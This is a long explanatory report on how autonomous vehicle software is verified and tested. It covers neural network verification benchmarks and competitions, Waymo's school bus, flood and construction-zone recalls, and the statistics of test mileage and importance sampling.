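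No advisory, however, could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. The strongest pull-up in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². Even at that rate, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s loses 20.1 feet in the first second and another 9.4 in the next. That leaves 99.5 feet, which is too little to satisfy the requirement. The two aircraft are also still 23 seconds from meeting horizontally at that point. A near miss requires them to be close both vertically and horizontally, but the benchmark's rule checks only the vertical distance. A violation can therefore be mathematically correct without being a near miss.

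### Steering an aircraft by camera

VerticalCAS receives exact numbers, whereas TaxiNet, a research network that Boeing developed, uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centre line while it taxis. Nobody can list all the images the camera might capture. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing other changes in the scene. They then joined this image generator to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of a shrunken camera image.

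They could then analyse this combined network together with the aircraft's motion. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre for every image the generator could produce within the chosen limits. Because the generator is a kind of simulator, the proof is subject to a reality gap, and it doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, such as one with a puddle or an unusual shadow.

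Later work replaced the steering network with simple linear formulas, one for each region of positions and headings, plus a margin for error. This makes the motion easier to analyse, provided that the network's output stays within the margin. Ladner and colleagues include 60 queries that check whether it does. Nine verifiers settled all 60, and all nine found that 59 hold. In the remaining region, the network's output can fall outside the margin, so engineers would have to widen the margin there before relying on the motion analysis.

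Small overestimates compound when an analysis repeats them at every step. If a controller removes a fifth of an aircraft's distance from the centre line each second, an aircraft that starts 2 to 3 metres away will be 1.6 to 2.4 metres away after one second. Interval arithmetic does not track the link between distance and correction, so it combines the smallest distance with the largest correction, and vice versa, which gives 1.4 to 2.6 metres. The calculated range widens by a fifth each second, while the real one narrows by a fifth. After 20 seconds the aircraft is within 4 centimetres of the centre line, but the calculated range is 38 metres wide, too wide to prove anything useful.

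Sasaki and colleagues report a similar problem with a spacecraft-docking controller. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the range that CORA calculated grew until it was useless. Another verifier, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its team halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the speed limit's nonlinear formula, since the controller and the spacecraft's motion are fairly simple.

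Verifiers did better on other closed-loop cases. Four proved that a cruise-control network keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down, each in at most 3.2 seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a drone settles at a set height. CROWN-Reach divided the starting conditions into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove the same property. All the controllers in the 2026 tests are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

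These proofs also depend on how engineers model time. Three verifiers proved that a network updating its command 20 times a second would bring a swinging pendulum into the required range. A fourth verifier, immrax, could represent only a controller that acts continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. A proof for a vehicle would therefore need to use the update rate and delays of the vehicle's computer.

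### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests networks on their own, without a moving vehicle, so the networks can be much larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won its main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%). It bounds a network's output with linear formulas. Where those bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and uses a graphics processor to work on many of them at once.

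The overall figure mixes very different tasks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of them.

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object recognition with a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
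| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to resist image changes | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The first two rows show that the number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The large classifier has thousands of times more parameters than an ACAS Xu network, but some of its queries let only a single pixel vary. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller than the classifier, yet no verifier proved any of their 45 properties, and at least 36 are false. Those properties allow slight changes to every pixel, and a property is false if even one combination of changes alters the network's classification.

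The training results behind the last row are more informative than the row itself, which is a deliberately hard selection. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classifies 83.5% of small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Developers can make a network easier to verify, but a pedestrian detector with accuracy this low would be useless.

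### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the judges penalised as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool gave 955 such answers because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

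The judges can miss a false proof because they usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept a proof unless another team produces a valid counterexample. On 200 queries about image classifiers, a verifier called ACT reported a proof every time, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. Its proofs may have been correct, but the judges had rejected seven of its 72 answers on another benchmark. Some designers now hide counterexamples in their benchmarks to expose false proofs.

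Rounding causes a subtler problem. The proof for the two-neuron network reached exactly 0.7, so a tiny rounding error could push the calculated limit below the requirement. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer rounds after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers therefore can't rule out faults in the software that runs the network. It provides 912 test problems in C code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, for verifiers that account for rounding.

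### The set that nobody can write down

The delivery vehicle's detector must, above all, output a box around the pedestrian in every image that contains one. This property is easy to state in English, but nobody can specify *X*, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Such a definition could itself be used as a perfect detector, so the neural network would be unnecessary.

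Engineers therefore prove something narrower. They take one photograph with a known pedestrian and let *X* be all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, such as 2/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof is useful against faint noise and some deliberate attacks, but it covers very little of what happens on a street. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat change by much more than 2/255, so the next camera frame can already lie outside *X*.

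The indoor benchmark with the moving camera shows how narrow such sets can be. One of its typical limits on camera movement is 0.00001 metres. The delivery vehicle, driving at 30 km/h and taking 20 frames a second, moves about 40,000 times as far between frames. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range, so *X* includes images that combine pixels from different camera positions. Some of the six violations may therefore involve an image that no camera could take.

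Image generators like the one for TaxiNet allow larger and more meaningful changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a driving benchmark that uses one. One network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and another estimates the distance from the drawing. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. The best verifiers proved 8 of 21 queries and found violations in 12. A violation could mean that the estimator misread a good image or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two.

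The proofs for the simplified object detector come closest to pedestrian detection. Each must show that the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object, with enough confidence, after small changes to a 52-by-52-pixel image. Even proving this for every image in a test collection would not show whether the detector can detect a wheelchair user who isn't in the collection.

### Can engineers prove the parts around the detector?

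One reply is that engineers should test perception and use proofs for the parts whose inputs are few and easy to describe. These parts include small learned controllers, hand-written supervisors like the one for the parcel door, and safety filters, which check each command and replace it if it could be dangerous.

Planning for verification before training can make a small controller easier to verify. In one task that Sasaki and colleagues report, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that an ordinary controller does this, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of positions instead of single points.

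A proof can still be hard when there are few inputs, however. One VNN-COMP benchmark, on the stability of a simulated drone, has only six input values. Two verifiers settled all 80 queries, but the next best settled nine.

A safety filter for the delivery vehicle might apply the brakes whenever the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. Engineers can prove that this prevents collisions with stationary obstacles, provided the brakes perform as expected and the list of obstacles is complete and accurate. If the detector misses a person, that person isn't on the list, and the filter lets the vehicle continue. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the list is incomplete.

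An independent sensor, such as a laser scanner with hand-written obstacle detection, would make the assumption more believable but not certain. On the small model car that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested, the hand-written code also detected some obstacles too late. Adding a filter to an end-to-end system raises the same problem, because the filter still needs the obstacles' positions.

Despite this limit, the reply has considerable merit. Planning accounted for nearly a quarter of the bug fixes in two open-source driving systems, and in most of the unsafe track runs in California the planner had kept switching between yielding and going first. A model checker could look for this switching if its model included the small changes in sensor data that trigger it. Proofs about hand-written logic can remove faults that would otherwise use up expensive track tests, though they won't make the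 detector reliable.

### Why do so few engineers use these tools?

Automated analysis received only 3% of the ticks in the 2019 survey's question on autonomous functions, partly because of the work that has to be done before the analysis. Vojdani says the weakness of formal verification is how much effort the modelling takes. Someone has to turn "keep a safe distance" into exact sets of inputs and outputs, and a mistake in that step can make a correct proof worthless.

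The tools have been awkward to use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers concentrated on algorithms and treated good languages for stating properties as secondary. Until 2026, the competition's standard format couldn't directly express properties that relate a network's output to its input. The TaxiNet benchmark's creators had to add layers to the network to express what they wanted to check. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition either need third-party commercial software for at least some tasks or can optionally use it.

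A proof also applies only to one exact set of weights, so developers have to verify a network again after they retrain or convert it, but a computer can repeat the checks overnight without a track or a test driver. The new version of the format also allows properties that involve two networks. For a small enough network, engineers could check whether the converted version ever differs from the original by more than a set amount, which would cover far more inputs than a frame-by-frame comparison.

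These obstacles are visible mainly to people who build verifiers, and practising engineers may have other reasons for not using them. Some may not know that the tools exist, or may gain nothing from a proof if certification rules give no credit for it. Immaturity alone doesn't explain the low use, at least for ordinary code, since *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for tools that verify conventional programs.

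Verification tools are becoming easier to use. MATLAB, which many control engineers already use, has been able to connect to α,β-CROWN since its first 2026 release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users how to work through the aviation example. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes add-ons that let AI coding agents choose from more than 60 verifiers, run them and explain the results, which used to require an expert.

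AI may also increase the demand for proofs, because it produces code faster than people can review it. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream for this reason (reported in Willison, 2025). *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes passing AI-written code for safety-critical systems through a chain of models and formal checks, since the code alone doesn't provide the evidence that certification requires.

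AI can also write the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, took two months to build with Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. An engineer who relies on such a tool still needs a reason to trust code that perhaps nobody has read closely. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require every verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that the program catches any false proof of safety caused by a bug in the verifier.

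## Which faults fall between the methods?

Two parts of a vehicle can each pass their own checks and still produce a dangerous result together. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software over a fault of this kind. Its cars would slow or stop for a school bus, then drive on while children were still getting on or off. US drivers have to wait until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop sign.

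### An old rule meets a new predictor

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the behaviour came from two pieces of software. One was an older set of features that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features move a car if it is in the way of a bus that is about to pull out. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, introduced in the 20 August 2025 release.

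With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting at a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then moved the car past the flashing lights. Waymo reports that these features had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
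| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then continues |
| 17 October | The US vehicle safety regulator opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
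| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the 22 September event through field monitoring, its checks on cars in service, but only later recognised it as the first of a series. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Neither Waymo nor the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) states whether these were the same event. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened NHTSA's evaluation based on a media report about the Atlanta case. NHTSA had only this one report, but it thought earlier similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

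In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in how often its cars passed school buses and found the interaction between the two pieces of software.

### Which checks could have missed it?

Waymo did not disclose in its filing which tests it ran before the August release or how much of the predictor is learned. It also left the cause field blank, and its earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with gates and chains, gives no cause either. Any account of which check failed is therefore inference.

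Suppose the delivery vehicle had the same two parts. A unit test of the old rule would check that the vehicle moves when it is blocking a bus. The rule would pass, since it is designed to do this. The new predictor could also pass its own test, because its average score could improve even if its predictions for stopped school buses got worse.

A simulation that ran both parts together could expose the fault, but it might end too early. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped at first, so a test that checked only whether the vehicle stopped would record a pass a few seconds before the vehicle set off again. The oracle would have to keep checking until the stop arm folded in. The simulated bus would also have to reproduce whatever behavior led the predictor to the wrong forecast.

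A reviewer would probably have read the change to the predictor but not the old rule, which was in code the change did not touch.

Model checking might have had the best chance of finding this fault. Engineers could let the predictor output any forecast and require that the vehicle never move off while a stop arm is out. The model checker would quickly find a forecast that broke the requirement, and nobody would need to know how the predictor worked. But someone would first have to write that requirement, and the rule would have to be hand-written or at least simple enough to model. Waymo's fix has much the same form as the requirement, because the software no longer puts getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying still for its signals. If the filing is complete, the two aims could already have conflicted before August, but the old predictor had not triggered the conflict.

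Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspects a different cause. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), she links the incidents to a shift from modular software towards end-to-end learning. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two, and Cummings offered no evidence from inside the company. The recall report describes a prediction method and separate features that act on its predictions, so the software seems at least partly modular.

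Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that, whatever the design, either the behaviour was old and Waymo should have known about it, or it was new, got through validation and was not predicted from miles driven on earlier software. Waymo's filing supports the second possibility. Its software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but all on versions that preceded the August release.

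### What the November fix left behind

Waymo reports that it deployed the fix "following successful validation", but does not describe the validation. Austin's school district (Austin ISD), which has cameras on its buses, soon objected in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

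Those five are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, and some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. Later reports are harder to explain this way. CBS News (2025) reported that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January.

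In its recall report, Waymo counted only 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district may have counted incidents that did not lead to citations, or Waymo may have attributed some incidents to another cause. If there were other causes, the fix could have passed every test for the fault Waymo knew about while the other faults went untested.

### A wrong answer from a person

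One incident after the fix did involve something else. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but can't order a recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The bus was on the other side of a five-lane road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

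Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

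Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not explain why the software needed help or why the assistant was wrong. Its account is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

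Waymo replied that it would remain "a committed and collaborative party" to the NTSB's investigation. School Bus Fleet also reported that the company was working with the district on tests with school buses to better understand their lighting patterns. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing much the same, according to The Verge. These tests suggest that recognising active signals was a separate difficulty from the rule about blocking buses.

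The November fix, as Waymo describes it, sets which goal takes priority when a bus's signals are on. It would not help if the software had accepted a person's report that the signals were off.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). School Bus Fleet has since reported that a Senate investigation raised new concerns about how companies use such assistants.

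### Did the fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

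That majority does not show whether incidents became rarer, because the period after the installation was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the installation. If there were 12 incidents in those eight weeks and 20 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

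Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (also reported in St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and an incident leads to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman points out that Austin's reports come mainly from cameras on the buses, while Atlanta's depend on witnesses.

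The two sides also disagree about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Peña said in January 2026 that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman thinks their rate of violations may be ten times worse, based on what he calls "back-of-the-envelope analysis". Austin's district recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, mostly by human drivers, but far more humans than Waymo cars drive there. Settling the question would require data on how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

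### When Waymo restricted driving first

Waymo responded differently to two later faults. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the car's response to the water, so more training images of floods would not have fixed it.

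On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, it decided on a recall covering 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

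The second recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. In San Francisco, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes because their software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The San Francisco cases resemble the school bus fault because in both, two sensible aims conflicted and the software put the wrong one first.

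A Waymo committee reviewed the first six events in late April and the other seven in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). The company then restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the cause, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) listed 3,871 affected vehicles and described the remedy as still in development on 17 June.

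Waymo soon introduced new software that, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help in these zones. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. By 30 July, service had resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Newsradio WOOD 1300 and 106.9 FM's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

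An operating restriction can work before anyone understands the fault. The 13 construction events had at least two causes, and keeping cars off freeways dealt with both. With the school buses, Waymo instead fixed the cause it had found and kept driving. The district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

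Waymo has not explained the difference in its filings. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, so it may have thought a pause unnecessary. The cost of a pause may also have mattered, because a company can exclude freeways on a map, but school buses stop all over a city at busy times of day. Cummings told The Verge that a pause would take only 45 minutes each morning and afternoon, but the district had asked for more than eight hours a day. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

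### Seven faults and four methods

The table rates how well each method can catch seven kinds of fault when a competent team uses it. The ratings are judgements from the evidence on each method, not measurements.

| Fault | Simulation-based testing | Unit and integration tests | Manual review | Automated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding error in a hand-written part | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong for the errors it covers |
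| Bad labels | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| A retrained part that meets an old rule | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Conversion for the vehicle's computer changes a network | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| A sensor effect that the simulator leaves out | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| A situation nobody listed | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| An error by a remote human | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |

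Engineers have a strong method for catching coding errors and conversion faults because they can state the right answer. For example, a converted network should give nearly the same output as the original. The other five faults either lack such a reference or arise in conditions that the tests don't reproduce.

Bad labels can mislead the tests as well as the detector. Suppose annotators look at single images of school buses and mark the warning lights as on or off. In some images the lights are dark between flashes, so the annotators choose "off". The detector learns to do the same, and a test with labels from the same annotators counts its answers as correct. A reviewer who sees only that image will probably agree with the annotators, and would need the frames before and after it to find the mistake. A proof that small changes to the image don't change the detector's answer would show only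 that it gives the same wrong answer for similar images. A simulator has the correct label for each bus it generates, so it could expose the error if the simulated lights flash like real ones. Nothing public suggests that Waymo's labels had this problem.

Faults between a retrained component and an old rule are hard to find because there are so many combinations. A vehicle with 40 hand-written rules and 10 kinds of prediction has 400 pairs that could interact badly, and many would do so only in certain traffic. Engineers can test the pairs they suspect, but they have little reason to suspect a rule that has worked for years unless someone asks what it would do if a prediction were wrong. A model checker can cover every possible prediction for a hand-written rule, but in an end-to-end system the rule may not exist as a separate piece of code.

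A simulator can also leave out a sensor effect, such as a camera missing the flashes of a strobe light. Suppose a bus's strobe lights up for 10 milliseconds twice a second, and a camera takes 20 pictures a second with an exposure of 5 milliseconds. The camera takes exactly ten pictures from one flash to the next, so the timing repeats and it catches either every flash or none. For 70% of possible starting times, it catches none. A simulator that draws the lamp as lit for half of each second would not show the missed flashes, so the vehicle would pass every simulated test.

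Component tests get a "partial" rating because real recordings would contain the effect only if engineers had recorded that type of strobe with that camera. A camera specialist might foresee the problem, but most reviewers would not. A proof would not cover it unless the input set included such images. The vehicle might still detect the stop arm, and its other cameras might detect the flashes. Engineers would need to test the real vehicle in front of a real bus to find out.

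Most methods miss a situation nobody listed, because it is missing from the tests and proofs too. A reviewer has a slightly better chance of catching it. For example, one who grew up somewhere with frequent floods may ask what the vehicle does on a flooded road. The Waymo car did detect the water, so somebody had presumably thought of floods, but perhaps nobody had listed the combination of deep water and a fast road.

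Some omissions may become apparent only in service. If a situation occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter it about every five weeks. Test cars that cover 50,000 miles a week would take almost four years on average to encounter it.

An ordinary unit test can count dangerous behaviour as correct when a remote human makes an error. The test would send the answer "No" and record a pass if the car drove on, which is what the car did on 12 January. A simulation can include wrong answers if engineers think to add them. A model checker whose model includes human error would find that a single wrong "No" is enough to send the car past the bus, but it could not show how often people give wrong answers.

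A wrong "Yes" only delays the car, but a wrong "No" may send it past children, so the designers could require two people to agree before the car moves. If each person is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 questions. But if half of the errors come from unclear images that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong about once in 200. To find out which figure is closer, a company would have to test its assistants with the images and workload of an ordinary morning.

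## How do developers decide they have tested enough?

One approach is to drive the vehicle far enough without a failure to rule out a dangerous failure rate. Suppose the vehicle fails *r* times per mile on average, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, very close to e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence, engineers need a failure-free distance that a vehicle with that rate would complete only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

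*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without any such event | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

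A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The figures in the last column are larger because they allow for failures and require an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

The required test mileage also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to 64 million. The benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

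### Does the count survive a software update?

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with the conclusion, provided that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same and that mileage is the only evidence. If the delivery vehicle has driven only in dry weather, even a long record is little evidence of how it will perform in rain.

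Developers rarely leave a release unchanged long enough to drive 275 million miles on it. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June, according to Waymo. At that pace, roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the company would have to go about 16 months without an update. Strictly, the count restarts with each update, because a retrained detector may fail where the old one succeeded.

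Troubitsyna and colleagues report that some companies accumulate test miles in stages. They drive a certain distance with a safety driver, then add miles without one and extrapolate. A crash would spoil the statistics, so a manufacturer may argue that it was a freak event, that someone else caused it, or that the next version fixes the fault. But if the fix changes the vehicle enough to justify excluding the crash, it also weakens the case for counting the earlier miles.

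But discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful if the update changed only the parcel door. The seminar's participants proposed starting from a probability justified by other evidence and updating it as the vehicles drive. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a release contains no new dangerous fault, and expect any such fault to cause a serious event once every 10 million miles. After 20 million miles without an event, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 1.5%. If the fault would cause an event only once every 100 million miles, the same record lowers the probability only to about 8%. The method therefore gives useful reassurance about fairly common faults, but for rare ones the result depends almost entirely on the initial 90% estimate.

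Developers can also count less severe events, which accumulate faster. American drivers have about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a fleet with far fewer injuries will probably have fewer deaths too. But the ratio comes from human driving, and an automated fleet may have a different one. If the fleet prevents many low-speed collisions but occasionally fails to detect a person at full speed, injuries could fall by half while deaths stay the same. Driving past a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so an injury count would miss that fault almost entirely.

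### How can simulation estimate a one-in-25-million failure?

Simulation offers a third reply, because engineers can make rare conditions common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector reacts late in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the pedestrian steps out very close to the vehicle in one of every 1,000. Assume that the two are independent, and that the vehicle hits the pedestrian in 40% of the encounters where both happen and in no others. The collision rate is then 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.4, or one in 25 million encounters. The engineers don't know this rate, and if they tried to estimate it by random simulation, they would need 25 million runs on average to see a single collision.

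They instead make the detector late in half of the runs and the pedestrian close in half, independently. Out of 1,000 runs, about 250 have both conditions and about 100 end in a collision. Each of these collisions must count for much less than one, because the engineers made its conditions far too frequent. Its weight is the real probability of the conditions divided by the probability used in the simulation:

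(1/10,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) = 0.0000004

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs, 100 × 0.0000004 / 1,000, which is again one in 25 million. The statistical uncertainty is only about 19% either way.

That margin accounts only for random sampling error. The figure of one late detection in 10,000 has to come from real data, and if the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The two conditions may also occur together more often than they would if they were independent, for example because rain both delays the detector and makes people hurry across the road. The 40% depends on simulated sensors and brakes, so differences between the simulation and reality affect it too.

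Importance sampling measures known dangers well, but it is poor at showing that there are no others because it can miss faults that the engineers did not suspect. Only about 250 of the 1,000 runs have neither rare condition. If the vehicle also failed in one ordinary encounter in 10,000, perhaps because of a pattern on someone's coat, those 250 runs would probably contain no such failure, and the true collision rate would be about 2,500 times the estimate.

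Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver with the company's software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The study shows how the software handles dangers that people create, but human crash records contain no examples of mistakes that only software would make.

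### What does the largest fleet record show?

By 2026, one company, Waymo, was able to drive the distance that had looked impossible ten years earlier. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same cities, after adjusting for where its cars drive most. Up to June 2026, it counted 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

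Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used methods that its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals, and it lets others download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

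| | Waymo: crashes with any injury | IIHS: crashes likely to be reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

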